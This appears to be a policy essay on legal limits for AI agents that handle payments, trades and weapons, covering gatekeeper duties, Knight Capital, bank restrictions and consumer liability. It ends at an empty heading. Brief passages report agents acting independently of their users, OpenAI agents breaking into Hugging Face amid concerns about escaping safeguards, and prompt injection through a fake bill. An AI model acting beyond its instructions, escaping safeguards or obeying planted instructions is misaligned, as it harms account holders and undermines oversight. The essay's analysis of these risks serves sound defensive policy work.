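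Most of the Act's duties depend on what people use the system for. An annex lists high-risk uses, which bring obligations such as record-keeping and human oversight. The list includes scoring individuals' creditworthiness but exempts detecting financial fraud. The entry for critical infrastructure covers safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It doesn't list banks or payment networks, and no entry covers an agent that pays bills.

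The Act's priorities make sense for a law about people's safety and rights, since an unfair credit score can shut someone out of borrowing for years. For someone drafting a limit on connections, they look almost reversed, because a credit score is advice that a lender can ignore, while a fraud filter can stop a payment by itself. The Act also shows that a law can cover advice, since it covers credit scoring even when a loan officer makes the final decision. For some other listed uses, a system can fall outside the high-risk category if it doesn't materially influence the outcome, which is close to Missouri's wording.

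The Act does not regulate weapons, because it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. If a company sells the same image-recognition software to an army and to a road-traffic authority, it needs to consider the Act only for the sale to the road-traffic authority.

Amendments adopted in July 2026 narrowed the term "safety component". Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system used solely for purposes such as convenience or automation doesn't qualify if that use is unrelated to safety. As an exception, it still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety. The preamble says that a system's safety function depends on the purpose its provider gives it, whereas the exception depends on what happens when the system fails. A limit on payments needs a test of the second kind, because a developer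 could avoid a limit that covered only software "intended for payments" by selling its agent as a shopping assistant.

The amendments also delayed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the regulation's preamble, the reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. The rules for the listed uses, including credit assessment and critical infrastructure, now apply from 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. The rules for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry association. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

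### Drafting a one-sentence ban

Suppose a drafter borrows Ohio's definition of AI and its word "control", and writes:

> No bank or armed force may let an AI system control a financial account or a weapon.

The sentence is short and sounds strict. Five ordinary systems are enough to show what is wrong with it.

A bank's fraud filter learns from past payments and blocks suspicious ones. Blocking a payment is a way of controlling an account, so a rule barring AI systems from controlling accounts would require the bank to switch the filter off, which would mainly benefit fraudsters.

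A trading algorithm buys and sells on a firm's account without anyone approving each order, so the sentence bans it, even if it follows a single page of fixed rules. Some people would welcome an end to automated trading, but a legislature should ban it only if it intends to.

An agent that fills in a transfer for the user to confirm is allowed, because the user presses the button. This is probably the right result, but it depends on a generous reading of "control", since the agent may have found the account number and the user may have only glanced at it.

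The sentence also allows a program that ranks targets for an officer, since the officer gives the order. But if the officer has twenty seconds per target and sees only a score, the program has in practice chosen whom to attack.

The last case is a heat-seeking missile, which steers itself towards an enemy aircraft's engine after a pilot picks the target and fires. It is unclear whether its guidance system simulates a "humanlike cognitive function". If it does, the sentence bans a kind of weapon that air forces have used since the 1950s.

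The drafter has banned the fraud filter and the trading algorithm, may have banned the missile, and has missed the target list. "Control" causes most of the trouble, because it covers steering and blocking but not choosing. A revised sentence could ask who made the choice, and could use the EU's definition of AI in place of Ohio's:

> No bank, broker or armed force may carry out a payment, trade or attack if an AI system chose its recipient, amount, asset or target, unless a person with the information, time and authority to refuse has approved it. For payments, trades and defence against incoming weapons, such a person may instead set limits in advance on what the system can spend, or on where and for how long it can fire.

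| System | Result under the revised sentence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud filter | Allowed, because it only blocks payments | A customer whose account it freezes gets no protection |
| Trading algorithm | Allowed once a person has capped what it can spend | Nobody reviews each trade, and the firm may set a very high cap |
| Agent that fills in a transfer | Allowed if the user can check the payee and amount before confirming | The bank has to be sure that the user confirmed, and not the agent |
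| Target-ranking program | Allowed only if the officer could really have refused | Strikes take longer, and someone has to inspect how officers approve them |
| Homing missile | Allowed, because the pilot chose the target | Lawyers will argue about what counts as a target |

The argument about targets would start with missiles that search an area for something to attack. If a ship fires a missile at a stretch of sea and the missile attacks whichever warship it finds, the navy could claim that a person chose the target, which was any warship in that area. The US Defense Department's definition of an autonomous weapon raises a similar question because it depends on whether the weapon selects its own targets. A drafter could rule out the navy's claim by defining a target as one particular object, but that would also ban some weapons that armed forces already own.

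Without the word "amount", the sentence wouldn't cover an agent that adds a zero to the plumber's bill, because the customer chose the plumber. But software also calculates how much an electricity company collects by direct debit each month. That software could count as AI under Ohio's definition, and every customer would then have to approve each bill or set a cap. The EU definition avoids this by excluding software that follows rules people wrote.

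It also brings back the problem of the language model that writes a payment script. The EU excludes systems that run on rules defined *solely* by people, so a court might decide that the script still counts as AI. But the same reasoning could cover ordinary banking software that programmers wrote with an AI model's help. The drafter could cover only programs that no person had reviewed, but would then have to define "review".

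A legislature could instead keep the short ban and list exceptions, such as fraud filters and capped trading. Banks would find this easier to follow. But the legislature would have to amend the list whenever someone invented a useful system it didn't cover, and industries would lobby for their own exceptions.

The main drawback of the revised sentence is that a bank can't apply it from a payment instruction alone, which shows the payee and the amount but not who chose them or how carefully anyone checked them. The bank would need further evidence, such as a mandate the customer had signed. For an attack, the armed force that the rule is supposed to restrain would hold the evidence. The first draft was crude, but an inspector could have enforced much of it by checking which systems were connected.

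## Choosing who must enforce the limit

Once a legislature has defined its limit, it has to make someone responsible for enforcing it. For the plumber's £300 payment, that could be the developer that trained the model, the operator that runs the agent (often a company selling a service built on someone else's model), the gatekeeper (here, the bank), or the user who asked for the payment. One organisation can fill several of these roles, as an army does when it runs its own targeting software.

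A party can enforce a limit only if it can notice a forbidden action and stop it. It also needs a reason to do so, usually that a regulator can punish it for failing.

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop | How easily a regulator can punish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Requests to models on its own servers, but not whether real money moves | Payment requests from those models, but not from copies that people have downloaded | Easily, if it is a large company in the same country |
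| Operator | The user's instructions and every tool call | Anything its own agent does | Easily if it is a company, but anyone with a laptop can be an operator |
| Gatekeeper | Every payment from its accounts, but not who chose it | Every payment from its accounts | Easily, because it needs a licence |
| User | What they meant the agent to do, but often not what it is doing | The agent, if they notice in time | Only one at a time, and many can't pay a large fine |

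An AI agent's operator has the most information about a payment. It can tell that the customer asked for £300 and that the agent is about to send £3,000, whereas the bank sees only an instruction to send £3,000. But a fraudster who runs his own agent is its operator, and he won't enforce a limit on himself. His payment still has to go through a bank, so a limit enforced by the bank would apply to him.

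A legislature could reach most of the agents in use by regulating perhaps a dozen large developers. But a developer sees only text, and a request to pay a plumber looks much the same whether it goes to a real bank or to a programmer's test program.

Regulators faced this choice long before AI agents existed. They made brokers responsible for trading software and utilities responsible for software in power plants, while Congress tried to stop ticket bots by banning what their users did.

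### Stock trading

Most traders can't connect directly to a US stock exchange, so they send their orders through a broker. Before 2010, some brokers let fast-trading customers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's name, without first checking the orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, ended this practice with the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5).

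The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which settled a case under the rule, calls brokers "gatekeepers to the financial markets" and sets out their main duties. A broker must have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if the order looks like an error or would take the customer or the broker over a pre-set credit or capital limit. The broker must keep a written description of these controls and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

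The rule also puts the controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so that a trader can't raise its own limit or switch it off. A rule for AI agents would need a similar requirement, because an agent with a customer's password can raise any spending cap that the customer can raise from inside an app.

The SEC's rule covers every order, whether a person or a program placed it, so the SEC didn't have to define an algorithm. Each broker sets its own limits, as long as the controls are "reasonably designed". This makes sense because brokers differ so much in size, but a broker could set a limit too high to stop anything.

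#### Knight Capital

The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital's software went wrong on 1 August 2012. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges, ran on eight servers. When Knight installed new code on them in late July, a technician missed one.

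That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new system reused the setting that had once turned that code on. The old code was supposed to stop sending small orders once it had filled the customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part that tracked how much had been filled, and never retested the rest.

The eighth server received 212 customer orders that morning and kept sending small orders for each one. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

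Knight's staff had several chances to stop this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the disused code, but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building in one account but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers run the disused code as well.

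An automatic limit could have stopped the trading before anyone understood the problem. Knight had set a $2 million limit on positions in the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but hadn't linked it to the software that sent the orders. Its monitoring screen didn't display the limits, so staff could see that the account had passed its limit only if they already knew what the limit was. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because one of its trading groups had one for some of its strategies.

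Knight's unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion after 45 minutes. If they grew at a steady rate, Knight was adding roughly $2.5 million a second, and the $2 million limit would have stopped the trading within the first second if it had worked.

A limit on losses would have taken longer to stop the router. Averaged over the 45 minutes, Knight lost about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, a $2 million loss limit would have stopped the router after about 12 seconds, a $10 million limit after about a minute, and a $50 million limit after about five minutes. Even the $50 million limit would have saved Knight roughly $410 million.

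The estimates for loss limits are probably optimistic. Knight may have lost some of the money later, when it sold the shares, and its monitoring system lagged when trading was heavy. A limit on positions, or on orders sent, is more dependable because a broker can count orders as they leave but has to wait for prices to calculate its losses.

A tight limit can also do harm. The account with the $2 million limit held positions from several sources, so a bookkeeping backlog could have pushed it past the limit. If that had shut down the whole firm, a tenth of US share trading could have halted. The SEC pointed to a more precise check, comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A router that has received 212 orders and sent out millions is clearly broken. An agent's operator could likewise compare the number of payments with the number of bills the customer asked it to pay.

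#### Why the rule failed to stop it

The Market Access Rule requires a broker to check the orders a customer's program sends to the exchange. In Knight's case, the faulty program belonged to Knight, which was itself the broker. Knight was therefore checking its own software, and no other firm had a duty to stop its orders before they reached the market.

Knight's certification and reviews didn't make up for this. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. He should have certified that its controls did comply, but he didn't notice the difference. Staff disagreed about whether some reviews required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that they existed. In October 2011 the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. Knight made changes to prevent that error but didn't look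 for others like it.

An outside test would probably have been more useful than the certificate. A supervisor could have asked Knight to send a dummy order that took the account over $2 million, and watched whether the router stopped. The same test would work on any gatekeeper that runs its own AI agents.

In the first case under the rule, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so the loss gave other brokers a much stronger reason to check their limits. But Knight didn't bear all the harm. In 37 stocks, its orders made up more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%, and some other investors got worse prices as a result.

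The rule can also shut people out. A broker responsible for every order has a reason to turn away customers whose software it doesn't understand, and a trader that no broker will accept can't reach the exchange. Gatekeepers for AI agents would have the same reason to refuse all agents, including harmless ones.

### Kill switches and the rule for traders

The European Union requires kill switches as well as limits. Since 2018, it has required investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once, on every exchange they use. Exchanges must also be able to cancel a member's orders, for instance when the member can't.

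A kill switch can cancel orders but can't undo completed trades, and someone has to decide to use it. Knight's technicians spent the 45 minutes looking for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. The SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it. A kill switch is therefore a useful backup for an automatic limit but a poor substitute for one, especially when the software can do most of its damage in the first few minutes.

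US regulators also tried to regulate the traders directly. In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. According to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the rule would have required some trading firms to register with the agency even though they held no customers' money, and to hand over their source code without a subpoena. It would also have prescribed the types of risk controls that exchanges and others had to use.

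After the CFTC revised its Reg AT proposal in 2016, commenters said that the proposal was too prescriptive, that its controls could overlap and that its benefits didn't justify its costs. The commissioners withdrew it in June 2020 by three votes to two, according to the futures industry trade association FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020). They instead proposed three broad principles for exchanges, which became final as the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles*. The law firm Morgan Lewis noted that exchanges might not have to add any controls to comply with the principles as proposed.

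Traders had an interest in the weaker rule that was adopted, but there was also a good argument for moving the duty to exchanges, since there are only a few exchanges and many traders. That argument is stronger for AI, because a regulator can read the rules in a conventional trading program but cannot reliably work out from an AI model's billions of parameters what it would buy. An exchange can enforce a limit on orders without knowing anything about the model.

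Limits at each broker or exchange may miss a market-wide problem. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change* that AI agents could worsen a market panic if they all responded to the same trigger in similar ways. Together, the agents could drive prices down even if each stayed within its broker's limit.

Breeden asked whether regulators also need something like a market-wide kill switch, which would restrict or halt trading if malfunctioning AI set off a crash, but she left the question open. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements' innovation arm to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. She said trading firms currently use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research.

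A switch that stops AI trading alone would work only if exchanges knew which orders came from AI agents. Exchanges could stop all trading without knowing this, but that would also lock out everyone else, such as a pension fund that has to sell shares to pay its pensioners. A public authority or an exchange would have to control either kind of switch, because no single broker could tell when it was needed.

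### Power grids and nuclear plants

The owner of a power plant controls access to its control systems and can block outside software altogether. North American grid standards require utilities to establish an electronic security perimeter around their critical control systems and to route outside connections through identified access points. US nuclear plants must protect the digital systems that safety and security depend on. The nuclear regulator's guidance describes several layers of defence, with data flowing only outwards from the innermost ones.

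A plant can enforce that one-way flow with a data diode, a link with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Managers at head office can read the reactor's temperature, but no software there, however capable, can send a command back over the link. An inspector can check the link without knowing anything about AI.

Nine government agencies from seven countries, led by the US cybersecurity agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. The document covers the computers that control physical equipment such as generators, dams and traffic lights. It advises plants to send data out to an AI system rather than give the system a standing connection into the plant's network. It also advises them to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved,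 and to keep conventional automation or manual operation as a fallback for any process that uses AI. It concludes that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

A plant often loses very little by limiting an AI system to read-only access. One of CISA's examples is a system that predicts a generator's failure 30 days in advance. It needs sensor readings and maintenance records but no control over the generator, and engineers have time to check its prediction before they replace anything. The plant loses more when a task leaves no time for a person to act. Some modern controllers already run small predictive models for jobs such as balancing electrical loads, and a plant that banned AI from all control would have to remove those models.

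A perimeter also doesn't keep out AI that is built into the equipment. Some industrial devices now include AI that may need an internet connection to work, and a plant's owner may not know it is there. The agencies therefore tell owners to demand that suppliers disclose what AI their products contain, where the models run, and any sign that the AI can give bad advice or act wrongly. Owners should also be able to switch the AI features off.

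Those demands show where a duty on developers would be useful. The plant's owner can block a connection only if it knows the connection exists, and the supplier has that information. But the guidance is voluntary, and a small water company has little bargaining power over a large manufacturer. A legislature could help by making disclosure compulsory for every supplier.

Utilities have a strong reason to maintain their perimeters because a bad command can wreck their own equipment and regulators can fine them for breaking the grid standards. They also pay for the isolation, since a supplier that could have repaired a fault remotely may have to send an engineer, and staff have to stay in practice at running the plant by hand. CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

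An army can use a data diode on a launch circuit, but a bank can't put one in front of its payment system because customers have to be able to send instructions in. The bank could still use one to provide read-only access, by copying balances to a separate computer that has no route back to the accounts.

### Ticket sales

Congress put the duty on users when it tried to stop ticket brokers from buying up seats for popular concerts. The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act, bans bypassing a website's security measures to exceed its ticket limits. It also bans selling tickets that the seller knew, or should have known, were obtained this way.

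Despite its name, the Act also covers people who don't use bots. In April 2026 a federal judge in Maryland ruled that it "unambiguously applies to 'any person'", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Live Nation says court ruling against ticket broker supports the company’s bid*. The Act's drafters avoided the problems of defining software by banning a kind of conduct. The Act prohibits a broker from typing in fifty false names by hand, but it allows a fan to have an AI agent buy two tickets within the limit.

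#### Cases and money

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought no cases under the Act in its first four years. In January 2021 it took action against three New York brokers that had allegedly used automated software and hundreds of fictitious accounts to buy more than 150,000 tickets. The FTC (2021) announced judgments of more than $31 million but suspended most of that because the brokers couldn't pay. They agreed to pay $3.7 million.

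The next case, against the broker Key Investment Group, came in August 2025. The National Consumers League, a campaign group, complained that this was only the second time in nearly a decade that the FTC had enforced the Act. Enforcement has since become more frequent. In September 2025 the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation. In July 2026 the broker Elite Events settled. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) sets a penalty of $10,758,000 but suspends the rest once the defendants pay $300,000. In October the government sued REPS & Company, which it accuses of buying more than 18 million tickets and making $120 million by reselling them, according to WSOC TV's *US government tries to crack down on alleged resale ticket schemes* (2026).

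There have been at least seven cases in ten years, counting the three brokers of 2021 separately. Four have ended in settlements, with penalties of about $42 million on paper, but the brokers agreed to pay only about $4 million.

The Key Investment Group case helps to explain why there have been so few. The FTC alleges that the firm used more than 13,000 accounts, with thousands of fictitious names and credit card numbers, and equipment that collected the verification codes sent to its many phone numbers. In just over a year it bought at least 379,776 tickets for nearly $57 million and resold some of them for about $64 million, according to National Law Review. Before an agency can punish a user like this, someone has to work out that thousands of apparent customers are one firm, and the website is in a far better position to do that than the FTC.

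#### A gatekeeper with a reason not to look

The FTC alleges that Ticketmaster had little interest in finding out. It could charge a fee when a broker bought a ticket and again when the broker resold it on Ticketmaster's site. The lawsuit puts the resale fees at $3.7 billion between 2019 and 2024, according to *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (Houghton, 2026), published by the music trade site Hypebot. *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules* (Houghton, 2026) reports that the FTC also cites internal messages as evidence that executives deliberately avoided stronger measures against bots. Key Investment Group says that Ticketmaster had known about and approved its methods since at least 2018.

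Ticketmaster rejects these claims, saying that it enforces its ticket limits and that Congress designed the Act to help ticket sellers fight brokers (Godoy, 2026, *Ticketmaster seeks to end US FTC's ticket resale case*, Reuters). Live Nation's lawyers add that the complaint doesn't link any resale listing to the evasion of a particular security measure. A judge refused to dismiss the case in September 2026, but neither side has asked for a trial before April 2028.

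The way Congress wrote the Act made this dispute likely, because the Act protects whatever limits and security measures a ticket seller chooses to use but doesn't require the seller to have any. Almost ten years after the Act passed, the FTC now has to pursue the seller through the ban on selling improperly obtained tickets. Meanwhile, fans have lost out, as in 2022, when bots and ordinary buyers together overwhelmed Ticketmaster's site as tickets for Taylor Swift's Eras Tour went on sale (Fortune, 2025).

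A ban on users may work better against people the authorities have already caught. The order against Elite Events forbids its two managers to use automated software at any point when buying tickets, to pay from anyone else's account or to ask other people to buy for them. These terms would be too strict for the general public, since they would stop a parent from asking a friend to get tickets. But a court could reasonably issue a similar order forbidding a convicted fraudster to use payment agents.

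### Dividing the duties

For payments and trades, the main duty should fall on the gatekeeper, since every instruction has to pass through it. How well the gatekeeper does the job will depend partly on who loses money when it fails. Knight bore the loss from its own mistake, while the FTC alleges that Ticketmaster profited from the mistakes of others. A legislature can decide who bears the loss when an agent makes a forbidden payment. If the gatekeeper does, it has a reason to keep its limits working between inspections. But it also has a reason to refuse agents altogether, so the law might excuse it from losses that fall within a cap the customer has chosen.

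Operators should have to supply the information that gatekeepers lack. A law could require an operator to attach the customer's signed mandate to each instruction, and could penalise forgery. The gatekeeper could then reject any agent's instruction that lacked a mandate, and the regulator would need to pursue only the operators that forged mandates. Complying would cost a company little, but it might be too expensive for someone running an open-weight model at home unless the mandate format was free to use.

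Weapons need a different arrangement, because a military command doesn't need a licence to operate and rarely faces consequences for a wrongful strike. The SEC could investigate Knight because it was independent of Knight and had the power to demand its records. A legislature that makes a command responsible for enforcing the limit on its own weapons has to give someone outside the command the same power, and the right to inspect the launch circuits. That could be a parliamentary committee with security clearance, or an inspector whom the command can't dismiss.

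## Restricting AI access to bank accounts and payments

In October and November 2026, several of the largest US banks restricted what other companies' AI agents could do in customers' accounts. No law required this. Some banks blocked the agents' software and others changed their terms. They differed on how much an agent may do and who pays for its mistakes.

### What the banks did

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 22 October that major banks were detecting outside AI agents in accounts, usually because customers had handed over their usernames and passwords. Most banks forbid customers from sharing these details. Some agents had also phoned the banks' call centres, and some appeared to act independently of their users' instructions.

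The evidence for agents acting on their own is thin. It comes from unnamed sources, and one bank executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell whether a user had authorised an agent. A bank in that position could easily mistake a customer's odd request for an agent acting on its own. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. The head of the broker Charles Schwab, who gets a daily count of blocked agents, said there were "not many", according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). Shared passwords were reason enough for the blocks, which began about a week before Mills's article, according to Beliūnas's *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (2026).

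*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase, which announced one of the strictest policies, will block outside agents until it has built its own tools to protect customers. Citi doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions, but customers can give certain data-sharing companies read-only access. Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that agents authorise, and it wants a person to approve money leaving an account. Morgan Stanley and Schwab also block outside agents, and PNC has restricted transfers and payments by agents it hasn't authorised. Some of Canada's largest banks have imposed similar restrictions, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026).

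Most US banks already allow read-only access or are moving towards it, according to Mills. It's a fairly small step, because they have long let budgeting programs such as Quicken read balances and past payments.

Other banks focused on who bears the loss. Under terms that took effect on 24 November, Wells Fargo may treat requests from an outside AI tool as the customer's own and may block some tools, according to its *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026). The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that the terms also free the bank from any duty to check whether the customer authorised an agent's instruction, except where consumer protection law provides otherwise.

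송 (2026) reports in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* that Citi's new terms hold customers responsible even if someone hacks their AI agent. PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, would rather make AI developers pay for accidents.

The banks also restricted agents of their own. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, several banks set up teams to examine their internal systems. BNN Bloomberg's *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), a Reuters story, lists what some of them changed:

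- They limit how long an agent can keep working.
- They keep passwords and records out of its reach.
- They give it fewer credentials and separate it from critical systems.
- They isolate test environments from the systems that run the bank's daily business.
- They plan how to keep operating if they have to shut an agent down.

These controls may prevent more harm than the blocks on customers' agents, because an agent inside a bank could reach many accounts at once. But each bank checks its own software, as Knight Capital did in 2012, and the controls are known only from unnamed sources.

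### Who pays when an agent sends too much

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits what consumers can lose to unauthorised transfers. Regulation E, which implements it, sets the amounts. A customer who reports a stolen card or password within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50. A customer who takes longer can lose up to $500. If a customer does not report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it, there is no limit on their losses from transfers made after those 60 days.

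Suppose a customer gives an AI agent her bank login and tells it to pay her bills, but nothing over $500, and it then sends a payment of $5,000.

A consumer who gave an AI agent her card or login would probably bear the whole loss if it sent $5,000 without her authority. Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority, and from which the consumer gets no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card or login, and the official commentary makes the consumer fully liable when that person goes beyond what she allowed. The $50 and $500 limits on her liability don't apply, because they cover only unauthorised transfers. If a thief had stolen her password and sent the same amount, and she had reported the theft the next day, the bank would have borne $4,950 of the loss.

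The rule suits a customer who lends her card to a nephew, because the bank can't know what she told him and she can choose someone reliable to lend it to. It suits an AI agent less well, because she can't judge the agent's reliability nearly as easily, and the company that can judge it isn't liable under Regulation E when the agent exceeds her instructions. She could try to recover the money from whoever received it, which should be easy if it was her electricity company but may be impossible if it was a stranger. She could also sue the agent's operator, if its terms allow that.

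Suppose she phones the bank on Tuesday morning to say that the agent may no longer make transfers, and the agent sends another $5,000 that afternoon. That transfer is unauthorised, so the bank bears the whole loss, though she still bears the loss from Monday's payment. She has to tell the bank that the agent no longer has permission, because reporting Monday's payment as a mistake might not be enough. She should also change her password, since the agent still has it.

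Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), in the version that applied before November, treats all transactions by people acting for a customer as authorised, including those the customer "did not want or intend", until the customer has told the bank and the bank has had a reasonable chance to act. Regulation E is more favourable to customers on timing, because it treats notice as given once the customer has taken reasonable steps to tell the bank. The law overrides the agreement where they differ.

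#### Agents that run at home, and agents that criminals hijack

Regulation E covers transfers by a "person", which means a human being or an organisation. If a company operates the agent, the company is presumably the person to whom the customer gave her login. If she runs an open-weight model on her own laptop, there may be no such person, and the bank could argue that she made the transfer herself using her own software. She would bear Monday's loss in either case. But if she ran the model herself, the bank could also refuse to cover Tuesday's loss by arguing that she cannot withdraw authority from herself.

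She should fare better if a criminal steals her login from the agent's operator and uses it. She never gave the login to the criminal, so the transfer is probably unauthorised and the usual limits apply. The Act doesn't let a consumer sign away these rights, so Citi may be unable to enforce its term on hacked agents in such a case. The case is harder if a criminal tricks the agent into paying by hiding instructions in a fake bill, because the login is still held by the agent she gave it to.

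*Agentic AI Payments* (2026), from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US retail banks, takes a similar view of the basic rule. It warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes, which could be costly. It considers new federal rules unlikely soon and perhaps unnecessary, and suggests private rules that would bind developers, merchants and banks. Banks have an interest in avoiding a law that would make them pay, but private rules could also bind AI developers, over whom bank regulators have little power. Lawyers expect the question of liability to reach the courts, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

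A legislature could fix the $5,000 case with a short amendment extending the definition of an unauthorised transfer to any payment an agent makes above a limit the customer has recorded with her bank. The bank could then enforce the limit itself. The amendment would also have to require banks to accept such limits, because otherwise they could avoid the liability by refusing to record any.

### Business payments

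Businesses come under different rules. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every US state has adopted, covers wire transfers and most other electronic payments that companies send. It also covers most consumer wires, which Regulation E leaves out.

Under Article 4A, a bank and a firm can agree on a security procedure, such as a password plus a code from a device. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment generally counts as the firm's own, even if nobody at the firm authorised it. The firm can avoid the loss by proving that the order didn't come from anyone it had entrusted with payments, or from anyone who got access through a source it controlled. A firm that gave its AI agent the password and codes couldn't prove that.

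But a firm can restrict in writing which orders its bank may accept. Suppose the plumber's own business agrees with its bank that one login can't send more than $500, but the agent using that login sends $5,000 and the bank lets it through. Because the bank ignored the restriction, it can't rely on the security procedure and would probably have to refund the money.

Article 4A lets businesses get a protection that Regulation E doesn't spell out for consumers. An amendment for consumers could borrow much of its wording from Article 4A, which has been in use for more than thirty years.

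### Open banking in the United States

US law gives customers some rights to share their account data but no right to have an agent move money. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires financial companies to give consumers their own account information on request. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) finalized a rule that would require banks to provide the data for free to companies the customer chose.

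Banks sued over the rule, and the CFPB, under new leadership, decided to rewrite it. In October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred the agency from enforcing the 2024 version until the rewrite was finished, so anyone drafting restrictions on AI access can't treat that version as settled law.

The Act defines a consumer to include an "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for an individual. Congress wrote this definition before people called language models "agents". As part of the rewrite, the CFPB asked the public in 2025 who should count as a representative. A narrow answer could limit the right to people with a formal duty to the customer, such as a guardian, and leave most AI companies to negotiate access with each bank.

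Even the 2024 rule wouldn't have required banks to accept payment instructions from outside companies. It covered information, including the account details needed to set up a payment. A US legislature that wants to ban agents from making payments therefore has no general right of access to repeal. It only has to require banks to block these payments, as some already do. Guaranteeing capped access would take more legislation, because it would create a right that customers don't have.

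### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European banks have less freedom to refuse payment instructions from other companies. The EU's second Payment Services Directive, which the UK wrote into its own law before leaving the EU, created a licence for companies that initiate payments from a customer's account at another firm. If the customer consents, the bank must accept the licensed company's instruction and generally treat it like one from the customer. The bank can block a company only for objective, documented reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access. A policy like JPMorgan's would be hard to apply to licensed companies, and a national ban on payments by agents would conflict with the directive.

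A company whose agent initiates payments for the public would probably need this licence, or a partner that has one. Regulators could then attach conditions to the licence, such as a maximum payment or a duty to keep a record of the customer's instructions. These conditions wouldn't apply to someone who runs an agent at home to pay their own bills, because that person isn't providing a service to anyone. However, the bank wouldn't have to give that person access to the channel it provides for licensed companies.

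European law also makes it harder for an agent to send $5,000 in the first place. Strong customer authentication requires at least two of three things: something the customer knows, such as a password; something she has, such as her phone; and something she is, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the approval must also be tied to the exact amount and payee. An agent with only the password would trigger a message on the customer's phone asking her to approve $5,000 to a named recipient, and she could refuse.

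There are exceptions for small payments, repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, and payees the customer has put on a trusted list. The law doesn't cap payments to trusted payees, so an agent could still overpay a company on the list.

If she approved the payment without reading the message, the payment would count as authorised and she would bear the loss. If the agent controlled her phone and approved the payment itself, she could argue that she never consented. The bank would normally have to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, but it could refuse if she had been grossly negligent with her login. Giving software her password and control of her phone might well count as gross negligence.

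The UK already has something close to a capped payment channel for AI agents. With a variable recurring payment, the customer authenticates once and sets limits, such as a maximum per payment and per month, and a licensed company can then make payments within those limits. The bank enforces them whether a person or software chose the payment. The largest banks have had to offer this for moving money between a customer's own accounts, and the industry has been extending it to other payees.

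In November 2025 the European Parliament and the EU's member states reached a provisional deal on a new Payment Services Regulation, which would apply after a transition period. The European Commission's original proposal required banks to give customers a dashboard where they could see which companies have access to their accounts and withdraw that access. This would help a customer cut off an AI agent quickly. The agreed regulation would also make payment firms refund customers tricked by a fraudster posing as their bank, but it wouldn't require a refund if an agent mistakenly paid ten times the intended amount, because no fraud took place. The UK's scheme similarly refunds up to £85,000 to people whom criminals trick into making a transfer, but doesn't cover software errors.

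### Ways to design the limit

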